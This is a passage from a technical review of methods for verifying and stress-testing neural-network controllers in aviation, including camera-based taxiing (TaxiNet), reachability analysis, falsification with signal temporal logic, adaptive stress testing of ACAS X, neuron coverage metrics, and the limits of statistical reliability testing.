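Backward search works for large networks but not for systems with many state variables. Halving the grid spacing in all five of ACAS Xu's rounded quantities gives 32 times as many cells. For a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the factor would be 4,096. Certificates avoid the grid, but the number of regions in a ReLU network can also grow quickly with the number of inputs. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking such a certificate has the same kind of exponential worst case as checking other ReLU network properties. Reusing a proof moves much of the difficulty to the people who prove the envelope. Teuber and colleagues describe the 270 ReLUs they handled as close to the limit for properties that cover a network's entire input range.

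More realistic assumptions also affect each method differently. If the intruder can turn, Bak and Tran's search has to consider every turn it might have made in each second, and the number of routes multiplies with every step back in time. The envelope method needs a new proof of its rule for a turning intruder, but the check on the network still concerns a single decision. A barrier certificate's third condition must hold for every possible turn, which makes a valid function harder to find.

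Any proof of safety must assume something about how the intruder behaves. Bak and Tran point out that an intruder that is faster than the ownship and manoeuvres to hit it can always cause a collision, whatever controller the ownship uses. Engineers therefore have to decide which intruder behaviour the system must withstand before they can prove it safe.

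## Controllers that steer by camera

Every method so far starts from a set of inputs that an engineer can write down, such as distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. An engineer cannot write down such a set for a camera, because each image consists of thousands of numbers whose possible combinations depend on the light, the weather and whatever is on the runway.

### TaxiNet and the missing set of images

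The usual example is TaxiNet, a network that takes an image from a camera on an aircraft's wing and estimates two numbers. One is p, the aircraft's distance in metres to one side of the centreline. The other is θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the line. An ordinary control law turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

If the aircraft is 2 metres off the line and parallel to it, this law steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the line. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the standard benchmark, which uses a small version called TinyTaxiNet. The aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second, the steering angle changes once a second, and the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. With perfect estimates, the loop would have only two state variables,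 and the tools from the earlier sections could handle it.

One property to verify might be that p̂ lies between 1 and 3 whenever the aircraft is 2 metres off the line. To prove it, a verifier needs the set X of all images the camera could take from there, but nobody has a mathematical description of that set. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out the same problem for a car that must recognise a vehicle 5 metres ahead, where the image depends on the other vehicle's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

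The benchmark shrinks its images to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which at 256 grey levels allows about 10³⁰⁸ images. These form a simple box, but letting X be the whole box doesn't help, because it includes an all-black image, which has no correct offset. Researchers therefore replace X with something they can define, and each replacement leaves a different claim unproved.

### Small changes to stored images

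One replacement takes a stored image x and lets every pixel vary by up to ε:

X = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}

X is a box, so a solver for open-loop properties can search it. The network is called locally robust at x if its output stays the same throughout X.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked this property on two networks that Boeing developed. Their solver, Venus, is sound and complete. It rewrites the network as a mixed-integer linear program, with a binary variable for each ReLU that could be on or off.

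The first network classifies obstacles that an aircraft approaches. It labels each image "vehicle" or "person", or reports a novel object if neither score reaches its threshold. The images have 255 by 255 pixels in three colours, and the network has about 100,000 neurons. Venus could not encode a problem this large efficiently until its developers made use of the fact that each node in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer. They then tested 20 correctly classified images, with a time limit of two hours each.

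| Largest change per pixel | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In one counterexample, changes of at most 0.01 made the network report a vehicle as a novel object.

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, one step is about 0.004. The stored image is then the only image in X that such a camera could produce in the first two rows, and the last row allows changes of only two steps. The network also has an overall error rate of about 30%, and the study tested only images that the network had classified correctly.

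A larger ε would not represent real conditions well either. A shadow can greatly darken part of an image, but an ε large enough to include the shadow also includes images in which arbitrary noise has erased the runway markings. It remains unproved that new images will be within ε of the stored ones.

The second Boeing network helps an aircraft decide whether to abandon a landing at an airport without a control tower. It doesn't use images. Its eight inputs are the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and one other vehicle, and its output is the probability of a collision. The system rejects the landing if that probability is above 0.75. The network has two hidden layers of 128 nodes, and Venus completed every verification query in under a second.

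For 50 simulated encounters that ended safely, Venus proved that the probability stayed below the threshold when every input could vary by up to 1.5. For 50 that ended in a collision, it found two counterexamples when the inputs could vary by 0.05 and five at 1.5. When only one input could vary, by up to 1, it found three counterexamples for the other vehicle's speed and one for each of the other inputs. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that the network's answers in some of these counterexamples may be right, because a collision may no longer happen if the other vehicle is slower. In that case, local robustness is the wrong requirement. The paper gives no units for the changes, although a change of 1.5 is very different for a position in metres than for a heading in radians.

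### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with the generator from a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN). The generator produces images for a given aircraft state, and a second network tries to distinguish them from the training images. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more convincing.

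The generator G takes p, θ and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂, called latent variables. These account for differences between images taken from the same position, and each ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. Feeding the generated image into TaxiNet gives a single network

(p̂, θ̂) = TaxiNet(G(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. The set X is a box again, and the method can analyse the closed loop as follows:

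1. Shrink the training images, which come from the flight simulator X-Plane, from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones.
2. Train a generator on them. The first version had 2.76 million parameters, so Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a plainer network with 232,000 to imitate it.
3. Run Julian and Kochenderfer's grid-based reachability loop on 128 by 128 cells, which cover states up to 11 metres and 30 degrees either way. In each cell, bound the steering angle over all values of the latent variables.

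Cai and colleagues reran this method from every state within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline. The reachable set shrank towards the centre and stopped changing after 22 seconds, when it occupied 661 of the 16,384 cells. Because the set no longer changes, the aircraft stays near the centreline indefinitely, as long as the camera delivers only images the generator can produce.

The aircraft can still leave the runway under this result. If it starts 10 metres out, pointing 10 degrees outward, it leaves immediately, whatever the controller does.

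The original method passes only intervals of steering angles to the equations of motion, so it loses the connection between angle and state. Cai and colleagues kept the connection by using star sets, which reduced the final set to 383 cells. Analysing two control periods at once reduced it to 240. The computation took 51 hours for one period at a time and 3,955 hours for two, in total across several machines. On a grid with cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-period version could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts within 9 metres and 10 degrees.

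It remains unproved that the generator can produce every image that matters. Sydney Katz and colleagues provide a recall metric that estimates how much of the range of plausible images the generator covers, but an estimate from samples can't rule out a missing image that makes TaxiNet steer the wrong way. The generator was also trained on images from the X-Plane simulator, so even perfect coverage would only reproduce X-Plane's version of a runway.

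### What the generator should be allowed to vary

The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning. Nobody can say whether z₁ = 0.8 represents dusk or a wet surface, so it is unclear which conditions the proof covers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that engineers must therefore choose wide ranges for these variables, which include images no camera would produce and make the reachable sets too large.

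They removed the latent variables, so the generator produces exactly one image for each state. They also trained it with a penalty for images that make the controller respond differently than it would to the real ones, since errors in the background matter less than errors that change the command. On a car-braking task and three standard control exercises, the ranges computed for the safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

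Akinwande and colleagues object that a generator with one image per state ignores the variation that makes cameras hard to verify in the first place. For a runway this objection seems decisive to me, because a proof for a single lighting condition covers very little taxiing. Their alternative is to keep the latent variables but give each a physical meaning, such as the level of lighting. The aircraft's state determines the layout of the image, and the latent variables z adjust its appearance by changing each value h in an image layer to

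(1 + γ(z))h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus constants. The box of latent values then corresponds to a stated range of conditions. Conditions that nobody included as a variable, such as standing water on the runway, remain outside it.

On simulated taxiing images held back from training, a generator of this kind with 231,000 parameters had a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.032, against 0.041 for the 232,000-parameter GAN. A version with 50,000 parameters also did better than the GAN. But average pixel error is a poor guide to the rare image on which a controller fails.

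Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification procedure on car braking rather than taxiing, which Cai and colleagues had already verified. The braking benchmark divides distance and speed into 10,000 cells and uses images of 32 by 32 pixels. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided using a GAN that produces grey images. The new procedure decided all of them, largely by working backwards from a collision. In total, it proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, which took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. A colour version, with the new generator and a simpler perception network than the benchmark's own, still had 1,825 undecided cells after 550 hours.

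These proofs also apply only to the system with the generator in place of the camera, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the system with the real camera. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* adds statistical bounds to reachability over generated images. The bounds don't assume a particular probability distribution, but such bounds still need data that represent the conditions of use.

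### Bounding the error of the estimate

A third approach is to assume only that the errors in TaxiNet's estimates stay within fixed bounds, and check whether the steering law keeps the aircraft on the runway despite any errors within those bounds. The proof does not involve the images, and the perception network can be any size because no solver has to analyse it.

A constant error shows how the size of the bound matters. Suppose TaxiNet always adds e_p metres to the offset and e_θ degrees to the heading. The aircraft settles parallel to the centreline where the steering angle is zero:

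0.74(p + e_p) + 0.44e_θ = 0,  so  p = −e_p − 0.59e_θ

A constant heading error of 1 degree moves the aircraft 0.59 metres sideways. A constant offset error of 10 metres puts it at the edge of the runway. Errors that change over time can move the aircraft further off course, because they can push it outwards just as it is already swinging that way.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compute the worst such sequence. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns each state x and time t a value V(x, t), the smallest margin the aircraft will have from then on if the errors are as harmful as possible. For taxiing, the margin can be the distance to the runway edge, l(x) = 10 − |p|. The computation starts at the final time T, where V(x, T) = l(x), and works backwards in short steps δ:

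V(x, t) ≈ min{ l(x), min over e of V(x_e, t + δ) }

Here x_e is the state the aircraft reaches after δ if the estimation error is e. If V is positive at the starting state, no permitted sequence of errors takes the aircraft off the runway before T.

In continuous time, this rule becomes a differential equation, which a program solves on a grid. The hard part is finding the worst error at each point. The taxiing law is simple enough that the program can do this exactly, because the worst error in each estimate always lies at one end of its range. With about a million grid points, the calculation took at most two seconds, though its accuracy still depends on the grid.

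Lin and colleagues took their error bounds from TaxiNet's mistakes on a test set of X-Plane images. The aircraft started on the centreline, pointing along it, and had to stay on the runway for 20 seconds. They verified that it would for bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors, but with bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller was no longer safe.

About one observed error in 300 therefore lay outside the verified bounds. A single such error wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, because the analysis assumes that errors are as harmful as possible at every moment, and real errors rarely follow that pattern. But if glare or rain on the lens shifts every estimate in the same direction, large errors might persist for minutes at a time. The analysis does not prove that the bound measured on the test set will hold in such conditions. Later sections cover changes in conditions after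 approval and monitors that check for them during taxiing.

The method also helps with design. Lin and colleagues used it to map which steering laws remain safe at 99.7% coverage, and found some. A law that responds too strongly to the estimated offset makes the aircraft overcorrect when that estimate is wrong. Responding too strongly to the estimated heading can let the aircraft drift off the runway while its estimates show it on course.

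### A rover driving in the dark

In Lin and colleagues' second case, a neural network controls a rover inspired by a NASA concept for exploring the Moon at night. The rover estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, its assumed error bound grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

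The network imitates a conventional controller that plans ahead. The worst error no longer has a simple formula, so α,β-CROWN first bounds the network's commands over all position estimates within the error bound, at each of 100 million combinations of state and time. This took about 30 minutes, and the value calculation took another 20 seconds. The region of states that the method could not prove safe was larger for the network than for the original controller, partly because the network imitates that controller imperfectly and partly because the bounds on the network's commands are loose.

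For the original controller, Lin and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case calculation found. They also used the calculation to derive a rule for when the rover must turn on its lights. The rule keeps the rover safe if the assumed rate of error growth, which they did not measure, is right.

On a simpler rover task, the star-set tool NNV produced a region of possibly unsafe states 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the Hamilton-Jacobi method's. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. But like other grid methods, it suits only systems with few state variables. The rover and the taxiing aircraft have three each.

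### Landing by camera

Vision-based landing has the same problem, but the aircraft moves faster and in more directions. A typical system finds the runway, or particular points on it, in the camera image, then calculates the aircraft's position and sends it to the guidance system. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset of runway images, cites an earlier study by Kouvaros and others that proved robustness guarantees for a network that finds such points. These guarantees apply to the perception stage and do not cover the aircraft's path.

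*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) models image changes geometrically instead of letting each pixel change independently. A homography relates two pictures of a flat surface taken from different positions, so it can describe how a runway's appearance changes when the camera moves. The range of views then depends on a few physical quantities, although the geometry doesn't account for changes in weather or light.

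The paper tests this on a network that decides whether a runway is visible, using images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to keep verification feasible. An image counts as showing a runway if the runway occupies more than 25 pixels, and as showing none if it occupies less than one. The dataset leaves out images in between to separate the two classes more clearly. This also removes distant runways that are just coming into view, which are probably the hardest cases for a landing system. The test cases come only from images the network already classifies correctly.

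*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) observes that developers often fall back on testing with images held back from training. It proposes examining the internal features a landing network computes between image and output, but acknowledges that fully explaining a modern network is not feasible. Held-out images can reveal errors only in the conditions they represent, and *LARD 2.0* finds that studies of camera-based landing typically rely on proprietary images or a single simulator. These studies also rarely detail their operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, so outsiders have difficulty judging how far the results apply.

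## Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification needs only a simulator, whereas the proofs described so far need equations or sets of inputs that a solver can handle. Engineers decide what may vary from one simulated flight to the next, such as the starting state, gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft, and a program searches for a combination that makes the aircraft violate a requirement. The simulator can contain detailed sensor models and the actual flight software because the program does not have to analyse them. Anyone can replay a counterexample that the search finds, but a search that finds none does not prove that the aircraft always meets the requirement.

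When a property is false, a search for counterexamples may show this sooner than a prover. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) tested the ACAS Xu networks on sampled inputs, 150 per round, and found a counterexample to property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

### From a requirement to a number

A search works better if it can tell that one safe flight came closer to failure than another. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, provides a measure of this called robustness. In STL, "stay above 500 feet for five seconds" becomes

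G_[0,5] (h − 500 > 0)

where h is the height and G means "always". Robustness is positive if the flight meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't, and its size is the margin. Suppose a simulator records this flight:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (ft) | 900 | 720 | 560 | 480 | 530 | 640 |
| Height − 500 | 400 | 220 | 60 | −20 | 30 | 140 |

For "always", robustness is the smallest margin in the interval. Here it is −20, meaning the aircraft broke the requirement by 20 feet. For "eventually", written F, robustness is the largest margin. The requirement to be above 600 feet at some point between seconds 3 and 5 has margins of −120, −70 and 40, so its robustness is 40. If the aircraft must meet both requirements, the combined robustness is the smaller of the two values, −20.

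The calculation covers only the recorded moments, so this aircraft may have dropped below 480 feet between them. Mixed units are another problem. If an aircraft must stay above 500 feet and keep its bank angle below 60 degrees, a flight with 300 feet and 5 degrees to spare has a robustness of 5. A search may then focus only on the bank angle, even if the height limit is easier to break. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes ForeSee, a tool that avoids this by working on one part of the requirement at a time.

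### Choosing the next flight

The optimiser treats the simulator as a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the robustness. A gust that may change every five seconds for half a minute adds six numbers to the list. If a downdraught of 10 feet per second leaves a margin of 120 feet and one of 20 feet per second leaves 50 feet, the optimiser will probably try a stronger one next, or the same one at a worse moment.

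The tools in the competition that Khandait and colleagues report differ mainly in how they choose what to simulate next. Simulated annealing usually moves towards lower robustness but sometimes accepts a safer flight to avoid getting stuck. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and simulates next where the predicted robustness is low or very uncertain. Other tools build a fast approximation of the simulator, search it for failures, and rerun any they find on the original simulator. If a failure doesn't occur there, they correct the approximation and search again. This approach helps most when a single simulation takes hours.

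### The F-16 benchmark

The competition's flight problem uses a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The model has 16 continuous variables, and the aircraft must stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds. The search controls only the starting attitude, with the nose 63 to 72 degrees down, the bank between 36 and 51 degrees, and the heading within a 45-degree range.

Each tool had ten attempts, with a limit of 1,500 simulations per attempt. Four entries made the simulated aircraft hit the ground in all ten attempts, needing an average of 1, 123, 172 and 389 simulations. For one tool, ATheNA, its developers had studied the model's internals and set its search to favour a steep bank and a steep dive, so these counts partly reflect prior knowledge.

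A fifth entry, Part-X, also estimates what share of the search range leads to failure. It found no crash in ten attempts and put both the lower and upper limits of that share at zero, with 95% confidence. Either the failing attitudes fill a very small part of the range, or Part-X missed them, or the teams ran slightly different models. The organisers' checking software didn't support the F-16, so nobody independently confirmed either result.

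This F-16 has no neural network. A finite-state machine directs its manoeuvres, using hand-written modes and rules for switching between them. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a learned controller on a related open-source F-16 model. Their network sets the throttle to hold a commanded airspeed, normally 500 feet per second. The requirement limits the speed error, as a percentage of the commanded speed, during the last seconds of a one-minute flight. Beirami and Islam ran the network alone 20 times in each of four conditions.

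| Condition | Permitted error | Flights that met it | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5% for the last 10 s | 100% | 0.044 |
| Mild stress | 4% for the last 8 s | 100% | 0.030 |
| Moderate stress | 3% for the last 6 s | 90% | 0.016 |
| Strong stress | 2% for the last 5 s | 60% | 0.006 |

The strong stress condition combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle cap, sensor noise, delay and a sudden change in the commanded speed. Mean robustness was still positive even though eight of the 20 flights failed, which is why a falsifier searches for the lowest value instead of the average.

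The requirement became stricter as the conditions became harsher, and the stricter requirement seems to explain most of the drop from 90% to 60%. The average worst error in the final seconds, calculated by subtracting the mean robustness from the permitted error, was 1.4% under both moderate and strong stress. Beirami and Islam also chose the four conditions in advance, and an optimiser given the same disturbances might have found worse combinations. Their simulation is simple, letting only the airspeed and engine power vary and holding everything else in straight and level flight.

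*BEACON* (2024) applied an optimising search to the F-16's ground-avoidance system and to a neural-network controller, but that controller's task was to hold a magnet at a set height above an electromagnet.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search that is free to choose any disturbance will often find a failure that doesn't matter. An intruder that swerves at the last second can hit almost anything. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most probable route to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the goal as

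maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × …, provided the flight ends in a failure

where sₜ is the situation at step t, xₜ is the disturbance at that step, and p is its probability density under a model of the environment. The model might come from radar recordings of how pilots fly.

Suppose an intruder each second either keeps its course, with probability 0.9, or turns towards the aircraft, with probability 0.1. One ten-second sequence ending in a collision has three turns, and another has only one. The first has a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9⁷, or about 0.0005, and the second has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. The second is 81 times as likely, so adaptive stress testing (AST) should return it.

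AST hands the choice of disturbances to a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward has three parts:

- log p(x | s) for every step along the way, so that likely disturbances cost less;
- a fixed bonus if the flight ends in a failure;
- minus the miss distance if it ends safely, so that a near miss scores better than a wide one.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent that earns the most reward has found the most likely failure. The bonus has to be large, because otherwise an ordinary flight that ends in a near miss may earn more reward than an unusual one that ends in a collision.

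Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search as the learning method. The program grows a tree of disturbance sequences. At each branching point it mostly follows the choice with the highest score,

Q + c √(log N / n)

where Q is the average reward that followed this choice so far, N is the number of visits to the branching point, n is the number of times the program has tried this choice, and c sets how strongly it favours neglected choices. Now and then it adds a new disturbance. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a point visited 100 times has about 25 branches. When the program steps beyond the tree, it completes the flight with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

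The collision avoidance software came as a compiled program with hidden memory, so the search couldn't save a situation and return to it. Instead, the search chose the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

### Stress-testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues developed AST as members of the team validating ACAS X for the Federal Aviation Administration. They tested prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, which uses tables rather than neural networks to advise pilots to climb or descend. In the simulation, every aircraft carried the system, sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after later ones. The search could change how pilots flew when they weren't following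 an advisory, and how they turned or changed speed at any time.

In a search of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, 18 encounters produced a near mid-air collision. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory to climb. The pilot then began the climb from below the other aircraft, which brought the two together. The system reversed its advice, but because of the pilot's delay, the reversal came too late.

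The 18% is not a failure rate, because the encounters started from positions likely to lead to failure and the search then steered them towards it. The encounter just described has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the radar-based model. This figure is useful only for ranking failures by likelihood. It doesn't give the chance of such an encounter, because a density depends on the units and the number of variables.

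The search found 25 near mid-air collisions in 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 flights each. Some exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate, which they do by exchanging messages in pairs to agree which aircraft climbs and which descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others avoid it, but in these encounters all three received conflicting messages, so none moved to avoid the others.

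The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it. Other findings led to a judgement instead of a repair. Some collisions happened because one of two aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived into the other's path. ACAS X could prevent these by alerting earlier, but it would then interrupt many more harmless flights. Lee and colleagues considered such manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because the model left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots in advance.

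A variant of AST runs two systems on the same encounter and searches for cases where only one of them fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 flights, from ten of the positions, in which ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. It also found 39 flights, from 22 positions, in which only TCAS had one. In several of the 28 flights, TCAS had alerted earlier. ACAS X delays alerts to spare pilots unnecessary ones, and at high climb rates the delay left too little time.

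Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random simulation on the two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Tree search found more failures the longer it ran, while random simulation found none.

### Stress tests of learned controllers

AST needs no knowledge of a system's internals, so it can be used on a neural network without modification. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applied it to a network trained to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. In NASA's work on ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, the neural network is in the tester rather than the system under test. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* uses deep reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, and *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) explains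 that the system being tested is a large lookup table.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses AST on ships' systems. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the idea to training, using an adversary that makes the aircraft behave differently from its model. The study compares the learned controller with a baseline controller in 1,000 trials per setting, under both adversarial and random errors. The learned controller did better on every measure reported. Adversarial errors increased the control effort of both controllers by about 17%, from 5.05 to 5.89 for the learned controller and from 5.37 to 6.32 for the baseline.

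Unlike AST, that experiment measures how well a controller performs under difficult conditions and doesn't rank failures by likelihood. The learned controller had also been trained against adversarial errors, which probably helped it in that half of the test.

### Counting neurons instead of statements

Falsification has no natural stopping point. Structural coverage helps provide one for ordinary airborne software but is nearly meaningless for a neural network, so researchers have instead tried counting the neurons that tests activate.

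*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as the counterpart of statement coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several successors. The two-node network from the opening section, whose hidden nodes compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), can illustrate them. Suppose its training inputs ran from −10 to 10, so that each node's output ran from 0 to 10, and a tester tries x = 3 and x = −3.

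| Measure | What it counts | Result for the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | Neurons switched on at least once | 2 of 2 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 5 | Fifths of each neuron's training range that a test has reached | 4 of 10 |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs above or below each neuron's training range | 0 of 4 |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above the training range only | 0 of 2 |
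| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Neurons that were once the most active in their layer | 2 of 2 |

Boundary coverage can never exceed 50% with ReLU neurons, because their output can't fall below zero. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one form of MC/DC for neural networks, which checks whether a change in one neuron's sign can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

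The case for these measures rests on an analogy with software testing, which *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still presents in its simple form: tests that run more of a program's statements are more likely to expose its errors, so tests of a network should exercise as many of its neurons as possible. *DeepXplore* supported this with evidence that neuron coverage is harder to achieve than code coverage. The 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks.

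*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites a result in which just 25 random inputs covered close to 100% of a network's neurons, and reports that unusual inputs still exposed wrong behaviour after coverage was complete. The difference from the digit-image results probably comes from different networks and thresholds. If the choice of threshold can change the coverage score that much, testers can't use the score as a pass mark.

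Hard-to-reach coverage might still be worth having if it correlated with better networks or more faults found. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is evidence against treating coverage as a sign of a robust network. Robustness here means local robustness to small input changes, not the STL margin. The paper doesn't directly measure how many faults a set of tests will find.

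The two-node network suggests why the analogy is weak. If faulty training had left nonsense weights on the output, the two tests would still score the same on every measure in the table, because the measures depend only on the hidden nodes. Code coverage doesn't check answers either, but a programmer's mistake is usually in a particular statement, and a test that runs that statement may expose it, whereas a network's mistakes are spread over many weights that every test uses.

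Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by proposing finer measures, such as k-multisection coverage and the MC/DC variants, which require many more tests. Others give coverage a more modest role. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe a tool that reports six coverage measures side by side, which they tried on networks including TaxiNet. They present it as a way to compare measures and inspect a model's internal behavior during testing. This seems a reasonable use, even if no coverage percentage shows that testing is complete. A related measure, surprise adequacy, estimates how far a test input lies from the training data. It can help identify unfamiliar inputs, but an aircraft can also fail on familiar ones.

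### When a search finds nothing

AST found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say that in such cases it is uncertain whether no collision was possible or the search missed one. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) concludes more generally that simulations alone can't guarantee a network's behaviour in every situation.

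Running more simulations makes finding a failure more likely, but the chance rises slowly if the simulations are random. If failures fill one ten-thousandth of the search range, 1,500 random simulations miss them all about 86% of the time. A good optimiser should do better, but estimating how much better requires knowing how robustness varies near the failures.

Results in the 2025 competition depended heavily on the tool. One problem was a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Five of the six tools in the main comparison found no violation in ten attempts each. The sixth found one in every attempt, after 45 simulations on average, and the organisers' software confirmed all ten. An engineer using any of the other five might have concluded that the controller was sound. Part-X also found nothing and again estimated the failing share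 as zero. That estimate is weak evidence, because on a problem with five cars Part-X gave the same zero limits after finding violations in 19 of 20 attempts.

A search can also miss failures by concentrating on the wrong cases. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) questions whether testing a learned controller only on the hardest tasks is enough. When those tasks reveal no failures and nobody knows where failures lie, it recommends spreading the tests evenly over the whole range of tasks. A network that handles violent gusts may still fail in mild ones if its training rarely included them.

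Search results also depend on the shape of the permitted disturbances. In the competition's car-gearbox problem, one requirement is that a car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the throttle and brake followed smooth curves, Part-X found no violations in ten attempts and estimated that none of the input range would fail. When they moved in sudden steps, with the same gearbox, it found violations in all ten attempts, after 13 simulations on average, and estimated that 22% to 59% of the range would fail. Simulating an aircraft only in smooth gusts could miss failures in the same way.

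A search in simulation can't find failures caused by disturbances the tester left out, however long it runs. Lee and colleagues simulated sensors without noise and pilots who always obeyed advisories eventually, so their 200 searches provide no evidence about a faulty altitude reading or a pilot who ignores the advisory.

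## Estimating the probability of failure

A search that finds no failure does not reveal how likely one is. Random trials can put a limit on that likelihood, provided that they are independent and resemble real operation. Suppose a controller fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λ = 3/n and smaller for any higher rate. After n failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

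λ ≤ 3/n

The limit for catastrophic failures, described in the opening section, is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would simulate 3 billion hours in about 125 days. But this would measure the controller's failure rate in simulation, which may differ from its failure rate in flight.

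### Butler and Finelli's argument against testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the same case about ordinary programs. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are there from the start. The inputs it meets vary unpredictably, however, so failures appear to happen at random. If each input causes a failure with probability p and the program handles K inputs per hour, the probability of a failure within t hours is

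1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

A flight control system may handle ten inputs per second. To keep the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹, the probability of failure per input, p, must be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, a single unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to occur.

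Testing faster than real time helps with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives one input per day needs 1.3 years of testing to produce one expected failure at this limit. Flight controllers receive far more inputs, and someone also has to decide whether each output is right.

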